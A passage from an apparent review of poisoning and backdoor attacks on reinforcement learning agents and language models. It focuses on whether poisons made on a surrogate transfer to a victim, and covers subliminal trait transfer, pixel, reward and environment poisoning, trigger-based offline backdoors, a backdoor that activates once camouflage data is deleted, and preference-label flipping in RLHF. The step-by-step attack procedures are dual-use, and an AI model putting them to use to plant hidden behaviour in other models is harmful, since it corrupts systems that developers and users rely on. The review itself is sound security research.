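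*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem requires the student to start at or near the teacher's starting weights and covers only one gradient step. It does not guarantee that the student's later steps stay aligned with the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that as the teacher moves further from the shared weights, the student at first gets a clearer signal, but can later recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

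A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a version of the language model Qwen3.6 that was good at counting letters answered general instructions. A second copy of Qwen3.6 trained on those answers and improved at counting letters, in one setup reaching 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

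*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary because the student must have the same internal structures that turned the teacher's trait into changes in the numbers. But later experiments found transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

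*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models with versions that differ in their starting weights or in the text they learned from. Teacher models passed on a preference for an animal to student models through numbers. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

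| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the whole model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
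| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are not necessary for transfer. In both Pythia and OLMo, sharing the same trained model helped far more than sharing only starting weights. Sharing only starting weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it worked no better than sharing neither. The advantage of sharing a trained model was no longer consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from the numbers it generated.

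Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in Pythia's original training. Teachers made from the model after 85,000 steps had more effect on later versions of the model than on the 85,000-step version itself. Most of the variation depended on how well each version passed on a preference and how well it acquired one. How close together the two versions were in training had a smaller effect. These results count against a general rule that two models must be at the same stage for one to influence the other.

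None of these studies used poisons made from a surrogate's gradients. In subliminal learning, the teacher writes all of the student's answers, whereas Foley and colleagues' attacker could only change pixels slightly. Subliminal learning is also unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), telling a teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. These studies make different starting weights a plausible reason for the Atari failure, but they also show that influence can sometimes pass between models with different starting weights.

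### Agents that start from the same public weights

When a developer fine-tunes a public model, an attacker can use the same model as a surrogate. The surrogate and the victim are identical before the first update, apart from any new layers the developer adds, so a gradient calculated on one is correct for the other. The attacker starts with white-box knowledge of the victim and loses it as the victim trains.

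How fast an attacker loses the advantage of sharing the victim's starting weights depends on how similarly fine-tuning changes the two copies. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes only a small part of a language model. The parts changed in different runs overlapped much more than chance would predict, even with different seeds, data and algorithms. This overlap is encouraging for an attacker, but two runs can change the same parameters in opposite directions.

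Copies of a model can still end up behaving differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds and measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. With one reward, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the seed made more difference than the choice between two rewards. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) taught a robot arm from fixed recordings and found that the effect of the seed depended on the pretrained model. Fine-tuned copies of π0.5 showed no detectable difference in success, while copies of SmolVLA differed in whether the arm started to move at all.

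Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained Atari agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. A surrogate that keeps training on a victim's data can therefore become a poor stand-in for the victim, even if the two started with identical weights. Public weights should help an attacker most when the victim's fine-tuning is short and its updates are small, because the victim then stays close to the weights the attacker used to make the poison.

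## Experiments in which the attacker models an agent while it learns

A surrogate that trains on its own can become less like the victim, so some attackers watch the victim as it learns and keep adjusting their model of it. Several experiments of this kind lowered the victim's reward or changed its policy, although the attacker could not read the victim's parameters. The experiments differ in what the attacker changes, from single pixels to the wind in a simulated world. Some lack the comparisons needed to show how much of the damage came from transfer.

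### A replica that learns from the victim's screens

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN agent while it learned to play Pong from the screen. Their attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates the frozen network that supplies its training targets, but not the victim's parameters or exact architecture. It can change any pixel by a limited amount before the victim sees the screen, but it cannot change the score.

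The attack is targeted, since the attacker has a complete policy in mind: losing. It first trains an agent of its own with the sign of every reward reversed, so that this agent learns to lose. It also sets up a replica of the victim with random starting weights. Then, at every step of the victim's training, the attacker

1. records the victim's state, action and reward, and the screen that comes next;
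2. looks up what the losing agent would do on that next screen;
3. searches for pixel changes that make the replica prefer the same action;
4. trains the replica on the altered record and shows the altered screen to the victim.

The attack depends on pixel changes having the same effect on the victim as on the replica, and Behzadan and Munir tested this separately. They saved the victim's network at intervals during training and drew 100 pairs of consecutive screens from its replay memory. For each pair, they tried to make the saved network choose a random action other than the one it would normally choose. One of their two methods, which changes the pixels that most influence the network's choice, worked every time. They then gave the altered screens to a second network that had a similar architecture and had trained on the same replay memory. They report that more than 70% of the alterations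 "also affect" this network.

That figure is unclear because Behzadan and Munir do not define the effect they counted. Their version of Pong has three actions, which are up, down and stay. If they counted every screen on which the second network failed to choose the first network's original action, random choices would produce a figure of 67%. If they counted only screens on which the second network switched to the attacker's action, 70% would be strong evidence of transfer. They also report no test with random noise of the same size. The test used saved networks that were no longer learning, so it measures the transfer of test-time attacks rather than of poisons.

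In the full attack, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent playing without interference, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. This could have happened even if the victim had learned nothing wrong, because it chose its moves while looking at altered screens. The alterations may have fooled it at each moment, as a test-time attack does. The attacker also did not change the score, so the victim still received a true penalty for every losing move and could learn from it. To show that the attack had changed the policy, the researchers would have needed to test the trained victim on unaltered screens, and they report no such test.

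### An imitator that learns from the victim's batches

Sun and colleagues designed an attack that changes each batch of data after the victim has finished playing and before it learns, so the attack can affect the victim only through training. Most of their experiments use untargeted attacks. The black-box attacker knows the victim's algorithm and sees its data but not its parameters.

The attacker maintains two networks. One is an imitating policy that stands in for the victim. The other, called the adversarial critic, estimates the value of states from the true rewards. The victim may have a critic of its own, but that critic learns from poisoned data, so the attacker often has a better idea than the victim of how well the victim is doing. In each round, the attacker

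1. intercepts the new batch and updates the adversarial critic;
2. calculates the policy that the imitator would learn from the clean batch;
3. searches for a poison that would make the imitator's next policy as bad as possible, according to the critic;
4. measures how much the clean and poisoned next policies differ;
5. sends the victim the poisoned batch if the difference is large by the standard of earlier rounds, and the clean batch otherwise;
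6. updates the imitator on whichever batch the victim received.

The fifth step saves the attacker's limited budget for the rounds in which the victim is most vulnerable. For example, if the attacker can still poison 30 of the remaining 100 rounds, it poisons the current one when the difference is among the largest 30% so far. Sun and colleagues base this rule on the stability radius, the size of the smallest poison that can change the next policy by more than a given amount. The victim is more vulnerable in rounds where this radius is smaller.

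The sixth step keeps the imitator roughly matched to the victim, since both have made the same number of updates on the same data. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two cases, giving the imitator the clean update after a poisoned round and the poisoned update after a clean one. This looks like a mistake, because the text says that the imitator learns from the same data as the victim.) The white-box attacker skips this step and copies the victim's parameters into the imitator at the start of every round. The two versions are otherwise the same, so comparing them shows how much reading the parameters helps the attacker.

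The imitator learns in step with the agent, but their policies can still differ because the imitator has its own starting weights. Suppose that each update on a shared batch multiplies the distance between the two policies by some factor. If the factor is 0.95, only 8% of the original distance is left after 50 updates, but if it is 1.05, the distance has grown elevenfold. Sun and colleagues' agents made about 1,000 updates each, enough for either effect to become large, but they do not report how far apart the policies were. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari agents learned from the same batches as the active ones and still came to prefer different actions in most states, which suggests that the distance can become large.

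Sun and colleagues attacked four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, on five tasks with ten random seeds each. The tasks range from CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, to HalfCheetah, in which it controls a running robot. Most of these experiments were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the victim's parameters. In the black-box test, without those parameters, they report that the poison was "still effective, although worse than white-box poisoning". The text doesn't quantify the difference, so the result shows that some of the effect remained, but not how much.

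### Why a changed reward can work on both networks

One reason for the success may be that the attack can change rewards, as it does in the version that Sun and colleagues' appendix spells out in full. For the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the effect of the reward at step t on the updated parameters is proportional to

∇log π(a_t|s_t) + γ∇log π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}) + γ²∇log π(a_{t−2}|s_{t−2}) + …,

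where the sum runs back to the start of the episode. Each gradient points in the direction that makes a recorded action more likely. Raising a reward therefore pushes the agent towards the actions that came before it, and lowering the reward pushes the agent away from them. The parameters differ from one network to another, but this tendency does not.

Take an agent that chooses once between left, which earns 1, and right, which earns 0. If p is its probability of going left, the expected update to its preference for left is proportional to

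p(1 − p)(reward for left − reward for right).

With p = 0.5 this is 0.25, so the agent learns to go left. If the attacker lowers the reward for left to 0.4 and raises the reward for right to 0.6, the update becomes 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05, and the agent learns to go right. An imitator that wrongly puts p at 0.8 would predict an update of 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.032. The predicted size is wrong, but the direction is right, so the attacker would choose the same poison. A network that shares its parameters between many states is less predictable, since an update for one state also affects others, but the attacker can still reliably push the victim in the intended direction.

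Changing a pixel isn't guaranteed to have the same effect on every network. A slightly brighter pixel might make an action more likely in one network and less likely in another, so the attacker has to use each network's own gradients to find out which.

The method for finding the poison also suits rewards better than pixels. PPO's update is too complicated for a formula like the one above, so Sun and colleagues' attacker raises one reward slightly, simulates the imitator's whole update and measures how much the next policy improves or worsens. It repeats this for every reward in the batch. A batch of 80 records, the size they used for the algorithm A2C, takes 80 simulated updates for each step of the search. Changing the pixels of 80 Atari inputs, each with 28,224 values, would take more than two million.

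In white-box tests with a target, the same method taught agents to keep going right in CartPole and LunarLander, a game about landing a spaceship. Sun and colleagues also adapted Behzadan and Munir's attack to policy-gradient agents and strengthened it by letting it read the victim's parameters. It still failed in most cases, even with much larger changes to the states. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the agents choose actions. A DQN agent takes whichever action has the highest value, so a slight push can change its choice, whereas a policy-gradient agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities. If an attack raises one action's probability to 0.51, the agent still picks another action 49% of the time. Foley and colleagues' Atari victims were trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, so Behzadan and Munir's success against DQN is little evidence of how their attack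 would do against those agents.

### Changing the world in which the agent learns

An attacker who can alter the environment may not need a good copy of the victim. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked agents that were learning to cross a small grid of hills. The chance that a move succeeds depends on the difference in height between neighbouring cells, so the attacker can make a route easier or harder by raising or lowering the ground. The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make the victim learn to follow a chosen path. The success rate is the share of states on this path in which the victim takes the desired action.

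The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It practises on a surrogate, learning how to adjust the ground in response to the surrogate's current policy, and then uses that strategy on the victim instead of a finished poison. Training penalizes the attacker when the victim strays from the target policy and when the changes to the ground are large, so it learns to change the ground no more than necessary.

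Xu and colleagues trained one strategy on each of three simple surrogate learners, which used Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo learning. Sarsa is a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of an episode and learns from the total reward. Each strategy reached success rates above 80% within 3,000 steps on victims that used a different algorithm from its surrogate. The strategy trained on the Q-learning surrogate did slightly better than the Sarsa one and much better than the Monte Carlo one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a surrogate that explores more makes the strategy more transferable.

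These tests are called black-box because the attacker did not know the victim's algorithm, but it could read the victim's current policy, which is most of the information a white-box attacker needs. In a stricter test, the attacker saw only the victim's states and actions. A neural network called an encoder compressed a stretch of recent behaviour into five numbers summarizing the policy, and the attack strategy used these in place of the policy itself. A strategy trained on a Q-learning surrogate eventually did as well against Sarsa and Monte Carlo victims as the white-box attack, but it took longer, partly because it had to watch the victim before acting.

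Xu and colleagues explain the transfer by noting that the environment determines which policy is best, while the learning algorithm affects only how efficiently the agent finds it. If the attacker makes the path it wants the agent to take the easiest one, any competent learner should find it. But their attacker had complete knowledge of the environment, which is rarely realistic beyond a small grid.

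In *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker knows neither the learner nor the rules of the environment. It can adjust some settings of the environment, watch the victim's states and actions, and supply examples of the behaviour it wants. An encoder turns each observed trajectory into a summary z. The researchers train the encoder together with two other networks. From the summary of one trajectory, one network predicts the agent's actions in another trajectory from the same period, and the other predicts the states that follow. The summary therefore has to contain information about both the policy and the environment.

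The attacker tries to keep the following cost low:

(1 − ω)(1 − cos(z, z*)) + ω‖e − e₀‖/‖e_limit − e₀‖.

Here z* is the summary of the desired behaviour, e is the environment's current settings, e₀ is its original settings and e_limit is the most extreme settings allowed. The weight ω sets how much the attacker cares about keeping its changes small. The cosine compares two summaries of behaviour, not two gradients. If the cosine is 0.9, the settings have moved 40% of the way to the limit and ω is 0.1, the cost is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13.

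On the grid of hills, this attack did about as well as the 2021 attack that could read everything. The changes it made were large. By the time every targeted state had the desired action, the attacker had moved the settings 54% of the way to the limit with ω = 0, and 40% with ω = 0.5. A higher ω favours smaller changes, but the strategy then took longer to learn, with 800 practice episodes at ω = 0.5 compared with 300 at ω = 0.1.

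The researchers then tested the attack on deep reinforcement learning agents in LunarLander. The attacker controls the strength and direction of the wind and tries to make the spaceship hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. It can change the wind once every 80 episodes. The table shows how many changes it needed before the victim's trajectories were more than 90% similar to the desired ones. "VPG" is vanilla policy gradient, the simplest policy gradient algorithm.

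| Surrogate | Victim | Interventions needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | DQN | 2 |
| DQN | PPO | 3 |
| DQN | VPG | 10 |
| PPO | DQN | 2 |
| PPO | PPO | 3 |
| PPO | VPG | 10 |

The number depends on the victim but not on the surrogate. A DQN surrogate worked as well as a PPO surrogate for attacking PPO, even though the two algorithms train different kinds of network in different ways. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between victims to how often each algorithm updates its policy. These results fit an attack that changes the task, which each victim then learns at its own speed, better than an attack that relies on the details of an agent's parameters.

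The measure of success is weak because the similarity score comes from the same encoder that the attacker trained its strategy to score well on. A separate count of how often the spaceship landed would have been more convincing. However, Xu and colleagues also report that DQN and PPO victims followed the desired trajectories in the normal environment after training, so the wind had changed what they learned and not just pushed them along those trajectories.

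Such an attacker needs a lot of access, because it has to practise repeatedly on a surrogate in the same environment before it attacks the victim. Learning the strategy for the small grid alone took about 23 hours on a graphics processor, only a fifth longer than it took the attacker that could read everything.

### Test-time attacks and random noise

Once an agent has finished training, an attacker no longer has to track how it changes, and the attacker's stand-ins for the agent can be cruder. Inkawhich and colleagues used stand-ins that had never played the game. One learned to predict the victim's next action from the screen, another how much reward would follow, and a third the next screen. An attacker that can observe only the screens can train only the third, because the first two also require the victim's actions and rewards, respectively.

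Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a stand-in needs to rely on the same features of the screen as the victim, but doesn't need to make similar decisions. In Breakout, for example, a network that predicts the paddle's next position and one that decides where to move it both have to attend to the paddle and the ball. Their ideal stand-in has input gradients that match the victim's up to a constant factor, so only the direction matters, as in Demontis and colleagues' first-order theory.

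A fall in the score is not enough to show that such an attack has transferred, because any disturbance of the screen can make an agent play worse. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations transferred to trained agents lowered game scores at most slightly more than random noise did.

Suppose an agent scores 100 on clean screens, 60 with random noise, 55 with a perturbation made on a surrogate and 10 with a white-box perturbation, made on the agent itself. Compared with clean screens, the surrogate's perturbation lowers the score by 45 points and the white-box one by 90, so half of the effect seems to have transferred. Compared with random noise, they lower it by 5 and 50 points, so only a tenth of the attacker's advantage over noise transferred.

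Poisoning attacks should also be compared with random changes of the same size, but the researcher has to train a new agent on the randomly changed data, because the question is what the agent learns from it. Sun and colleagues made this comparison for their white-box attack, using a random attacker that poisoned the same number of rounds and pushed the rewards in arbitrary directions. In many cases the random poisoning did little harm, and sometimes it helped the agent. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, it had almost no effect, while the white-box attack stopped the agent from hopping forward. The poison's direction clearly mattered in those experiments, so it is more likely to have mattered in the black-box test too.

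Neither of the environment-poisoning papers includes a test with random hills or random wind. Such a noise baseline is most important when the attacker only wants a lower score, since there are many ways to play badly. It matters less in these papers because the attacker wants a specific behavior. Random wind might well stop a spaceship from landing, but it is unlikely to make the agent learn to hover beside one particular flag.

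### How these attacks differ from the Atari test

The table sets the experiments beside Foley and colleagues' failed transfer test on Breakout.

| Experiment | How the attacker keeps up with the victim | Aim | What the victim observes | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Trains a replica on the victim's records | A losing policy | Four screens of 80×80 pixels | Pixels |
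| Sun and colleagues, black-box | Trains an imitator on the victim's batches | Lower total reward | A short list of numbers | Recorded data, such as rewards |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Reads the policy or infers it from behaviour | A chosen path | Position on a small grid | Height of the ground |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Infers policy and dynamics from behaviour | A chosen trajectory | Position on a grid, or the state of a spaceship | Height of the ground or wind |
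| Foley and colleagues | Uses a separate agent, possibly at another stage of training | One action | Four screens of 84×84 pixels | Pixels, by at most 8/255 |

Learning in step with the victim is the difference that bears most directly on Foley and colleagues' own explanations, because an imitator that learns from every batch would largely remove any gap in training stage. But none of these experiments compared an imitator with a surrogate trained separately, so they do not show that staying in step made the attacks work. In the LunarLander tests, the attacker followed the victim's behaviour without modelling its parameters.

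The attacks also differ in their aims. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker tried only to lower rewards, so its success does not imply that a poison aimed at one particular action would transfer. The environment attacks achieved precise aims without the victim's parameters, but they did so by changing the task itself.

Most of the successful attacks were on much smaller problems. A policy network of the size Sun and colleagues used has only about 4,600 parameters in CartPole, where the agent observes four numbers and chooses between two actions. Networks this small can represent the same policy in fewer ways, so an imitator may match its victim more closely than an Atari surrogate could. The exception is Behzadan and Munir's attack on a Pong agent with 25,600 input values, but it may have worked more by fooling the agent as it played than by poisoning it.

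The strength of the change probably matters at least as much. In one test on SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data, Sun and colleagues poisoned every round and let the typical reward change by 0.6. Moving the height of the ground about halfway to its limits on the grid of hills is also a large change. Both changes have a meaning in the task that every learner can pick up, while a pixel change of 8/255 acts only through the particular network that processes it.

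Two experiments could separate these explanations. One is to repeat the Breakout test with a surrogate that learns from the victim's batches, so that it follows the victim more closely while the aim, the game and the pixel limit stay the same. The other is to rerun Sun and colleagues' attack with an imitator that trains on its own data. If the reward poisons still worked and the pixel poisons still failed, whether the attacker changes rewards or pixels would matter more than how closely the attacker follows the victim.

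## Experiments with poisoned fixed datasets

In online learning, a poison can reach a victim only through the data that victim collects. Offline reinforcement learning removes this obstacle to transfer because every victim trains on the same poisoned records, whatever its own policy would have done. In the five-square game, for example, an attacker might falsify the reward for moving up from S1. An online agent that never makes that move never encounters the false reward, but if a fixed dataset contains the move, every agent trained on that dataset encounters it.

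As with image classifiers, a fixed dataset also gives the poison the whole of training in which to work.

### What still differs between victims

Offline victims can differ in network, starting weights and learning algorithm. The algorithms differ mainly in how they treat actions that are missing from the dataset. A Q-network may overestimate the value of such an action, and an offline agent can't discover the mistake by trying it. Behaviour cloning (BC) avoids the problem by copying the recorded actions and ignoring rewards. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from the values of actions in the data, and TD3+BC combines value learning with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

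How closely a learner sticks to its dataset affects what a poison can do to it. False rewards have no effect on behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards. Even a learner that does use them may keep playing well if the dataset contains only good play. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why offline agents can be harder to mislead. An online attacker can steer an agent away from good states so that it never sees good play, but an offline agent can always learn from the good play in its dataset.

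Two networks can also form different value estimates from the same data, as Ostrovski and colleagues' active and passive Atari agents did. A poison that depends on one network's gradients could therefore fail on another, even though both train on the same poisoned data.

### Backdoors made with a deliberately bad agent

Researchers had attacked particular offline learners by 2019, but *COPA* (2022), a paper on defences, still described poisoning an offline dataset without knowing the learning algorithm as an open problem. Later that year, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, tested one such attack on nine algorithms. Their attacker

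1. trains a weak agent on the clean dataset with the goal of earning as little reward as possible;
2. picks 10% of the records at random and adds a trigger to their observations;
3. replaces the action in each of these records with the one the weak agent would take;
4. gives each record a reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data.

The agents controlled three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D) and a car in a driving simulator. In the driving task, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents did only 3.4% worse on average than clean ones. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, their performance fell by an average of 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in HalfCheetah, 64.7% in Walker2D and 47.4% in driving. The trigger had little effect on clean agents, so most of the damage came from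 what the poisoned agents had learned.

The attacker used one weak agent per task, so at least eight of the nine victims used a different algorithm from that agent. The averages by algorithm ranged from 44.0% to 65.3%, which is clear evidence of transfer between algorithms.

Some of the individual percentages make the damage look worse than it was, because Gong and colleagues measure each drop relative to how far the victim was above the weak agent. One victim in the driving task went from a return of −16 to −135, which counts as a 94% drop. But this victim had hardly learned to drive, since the best clean agent scored 440 and the weak agent −143. Of the four algorithms that did learn to drive reasonably well, BC, BCQ and CQL lost between 36% and 54%, while IQL lost only 9%.

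The attacker uses the weak agent as a kind of surrogate, but only to find out which action is bad in each state. An action that makes a robot fall over is bad for every agent. The false reward makes reward-based learners prefer such an action, and behaviour cloning learns it too because it copies the actions in the poisoned records.

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this design with a backdoor that stays mostly inactive until the developer deletes part of the data. Privacy rules may let contributors withdraw their records, and a developer can then retrain the agent without them. The attacker contributes two batches of records with the same trigger and equally high rewards. The backdoor batch contains a weak agent's bad actions, while the camouflage batch keeps the original good ones. After training, the attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage batch.

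Suppose the backdoor records make up 5% of the dataset and the camouflage 10%. A learner that copies the data would take the bad action about a third of the time when the trigger appears. Once the camouflage is removed, every record with the trigger contains a bad action.

The table shows how many points of return the agents lost when the trigger appeared for up to ten steps. A negative number means the agent scored higher with the trigger. As a control, Wang and colleagues also deleted an equal number of clean records instead of the camouflage.

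| Task and victim | Loss before deletion | Loss after deleting clean records | Loss after deleting camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

Deleting the camouflage strengthened the backdoor in all six cases, although the IQL agent in Hopper was already losing 936 points before the deletion. But these results do not show transfer. The attacker in the scenario does not know the victim's algorithm, yet in the experiments the weak agent always used the same type of algorithm as the victim. Wang and colleagues also chose the amounts of backdoor and camouflage data separately for each case. In Hopper, they used three times as much camouflage as backdoor data against TD3+BC but twice as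 much against BCQ. They say they did not test transfer between types of algorithm.

Judging by Gong and colleagues' results, a weak agent of a different type would probably work as well. The balance between the two batches is less likely to transfer. Algorithms may weigh conflicting records differently, so a mixture that hides the backdoor under one algorithm could leave it visible under another.

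### False rewards for an unknown algorithm

Xu, Gumaste and Singh's policy contrast attack changes only the rewards in the dataset. The attacker does not know the learning algorithm and cannot watch the training, but assumes that the victim will find nearly the best policy the dataset supports, judged by the poisoned rewards. The attacker therefore looks for good and bad policies in the dataset and changes the rewards so that the good ones seem bad and the bad ones seem good.

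In the simplest version of the theory, the attacker replaces every recorded reward with one from a false reward function. The dataset then looks as if it came from a different game with the same dynamics. The attack is certain to work if, under the false rewards, some bad policy's return exceeds that of every good policy by more than the victim can fall short of the best return.

In the five-square game, suppose the dataset contains moves in both directions from every square. The attacker lowers the reward for reaching the bottom from 1 to 0.4 and raises the reward for reaching the top from 0 to 0.6. From S2, always moving up now appears to return 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for always moving down. A victim whose policy comes within 0.1 of the best apparent return cannot learn to always move down, whichever algorithm it uses.

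Xu and colleagues tested the attack on several leading algorithms and standard datasets. They report that it worked in most cases with limited changes to the rewards, and did much more damage than reversing the sign of randomly chosen rewards. The theory does not cover behaviour cloning, because that method ignores rewards.

### Removing rare behaviour

A dataset has good coverage if it contains enough examples of the situations the trained agent will face. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that reduces coverage without changing rewards. The attacker groups similar pairs of state and action into clusters, such as "drive straight" or "turn left", and describes each short stretch of data by the clusters it passes through, leaving out repetitions. The attacker then finds the stretches with the rarest cluster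 patterns and slightly changes their states and actions until they match common patterns. In most experiments, the stretches were five steps long, and no value changed by more than 5% of the largest value in its state or action.

The theory behind the attack concerns how errors grow over several steps. If the trained policy takes some action in some state up to C times as often as the dataset does, it may follow a sequence of l steps up to Cˡ times as often, which is 32 times when C = 2 and l = 5. The upper bound on the error in the agent's value estimates grows by the same factor, although the actual error may be much smaller.

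The attack has two versions. One clusters the raw data and needs no surrogate. The other first trains an agent on the clean data, then clusters the features extracted by the agent's encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data in the same four tasks that Gong and colleagues used, then trained CQL, BCQ, BC and a fourth algorithm, BEAR, on the poisoned data. The raw-data version lowered returns by 83% on average and the feature version by 90%.

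The raw-data version does not depend on any network, and it worked on all four algorithms. For the feature version, the paper describes only one test with a mismatched encoder. The victim used a fifth algorithm, AWAC, and its return in Walker2D fell by 85%. This is evidence of transfer, but the encoder may have contributed little, because the raw-data version lowered the other four algorithms' returns by an average of 87% in the same task. A test of the raw-data version on AWAC would have shown whether the mismatched encoder helped.

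It is also unclear why such small changes do so much damage. Deleting the rare sequences removes them just as completely as altering them but did less harm, so lost coverage can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the attack also distorts the common patterns. They list only one random seed for each simulator, so the results don't show how much the damage varies between training runs.

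### Poisons based on value errors

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the largest changes to the records on which a Q-network has the largest temporal difference error. This error is the gap between a Q-value and the target that the Q-learning update moves it towards.

They start from the inverse-Hessian formula for the effect of one training record on a model's final parameters. They then drop the Hessian and assume that the Q-network's gradient has a similar length for every record, which leaves only the size of the temporal difference error.

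Let eᵢ be the size of this error for record i, and cᵢ the size of the attacker's change to that record. The attacker wants to

maximize Σeᵢcᵢ, subject to Σcᵢ² ≤ B,

where B is the budget for the whole dataset. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the budget gives eᵢ − 2λcᵢ = 0 at the best solution, so each change should be proportional to the record's error. If two records have errors of 1 and 7 and B is 1, the best changes are about 0.14 and 0.99, for a total of 7.1. Two equal changes of 0.71 would give only 5.7.

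The table gives the victims' returns in Walker2D, averaged over five seeds, at the most damaging of the seven settings tested.

| Victim | Clean data | Random noise | Gradient-based changes to random records | Changes in proportion to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,197 |

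Much of the damage comes from choosing which records to change. Even fixed-size changes to the records with the largest errors reduced CQL's return to 929.

These results do not show that poisons transfer between algorithms, because Qiu and colleagues do not say which algorithm's Q-network they used to compute the errors and gradients. If they made a separate poison for each victim with that victim's own algorithm, they did not test transfer. If they used one poison on all four victims, it transferred well to at least two algorithms, and its weaker effect on IQL could mean either that it transferred less well or that IQL is harder to poison. Making a poison with each of the four algorithms and training all four on each poison would settle the question.

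The attacker uses the Q-network to choose which records to change and in which direction to change them. The choice of records may transfer better, because different networks may have large prediction errors on many of the same records, such as a sudden fall. The direction is less likely to be the same across networks.

### Gradient matching on recorded data

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, the attacker uses gradient matching to alter up to 500 of the 5,000 recorded steps that a developer uses to fine-tune a world model. Returns fell by 4% to 25% across 12 tasks in the main white-box experiments, which used settings chosen to make the poison hard to notice.

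In the paper's preliminary grey-box test, the surrogate was a world model trained on one robot-arm task, soccer, and the victim was a multi-task world model with a different encoder. After the victim trained on poison made with the surrogate, its average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 in soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 in a pushing task. Both drops, 19% and 18%, are smaller than the standard deviations of the returns, which ranged from 382 to 692.

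Random changes can also lower the return, so without a comparison with them it is hard to tell how much of this drop came from transfer. In the white-box pushing task, random poisoning lowered the return from 1,784 to 1,476, while the designed poison lowered it only to 1,641. The designed poison did more harm than the random one in most of the other tasks. The grey-box test also put much less weight on keeping the changes small, so its results are not directly comparable with the main ones.

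### Poisoned preference labels

In preference learning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Training then makes a language model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Comparisons collected before training form a fixed dataset, which an attacker can poison by reversing some of the labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this attack on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without first learning a reward function. They consider a simplified "log-linear" model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, so training changes only the weights. They prove that flipping a label shifts this model's gradient by the same amount whatever the weights are.

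The proof takes only a few lines. Let Δψ be the difference between the features of the two answers, β a constant in the loss, and q the probability that the current model gives to the first answer being preferred. If the label says that people preferred the first answer, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − q)βΔψ. If the attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes qβΔψ. The difference is

qβΔψ + (1 − q)βΔψ = βΔψ,

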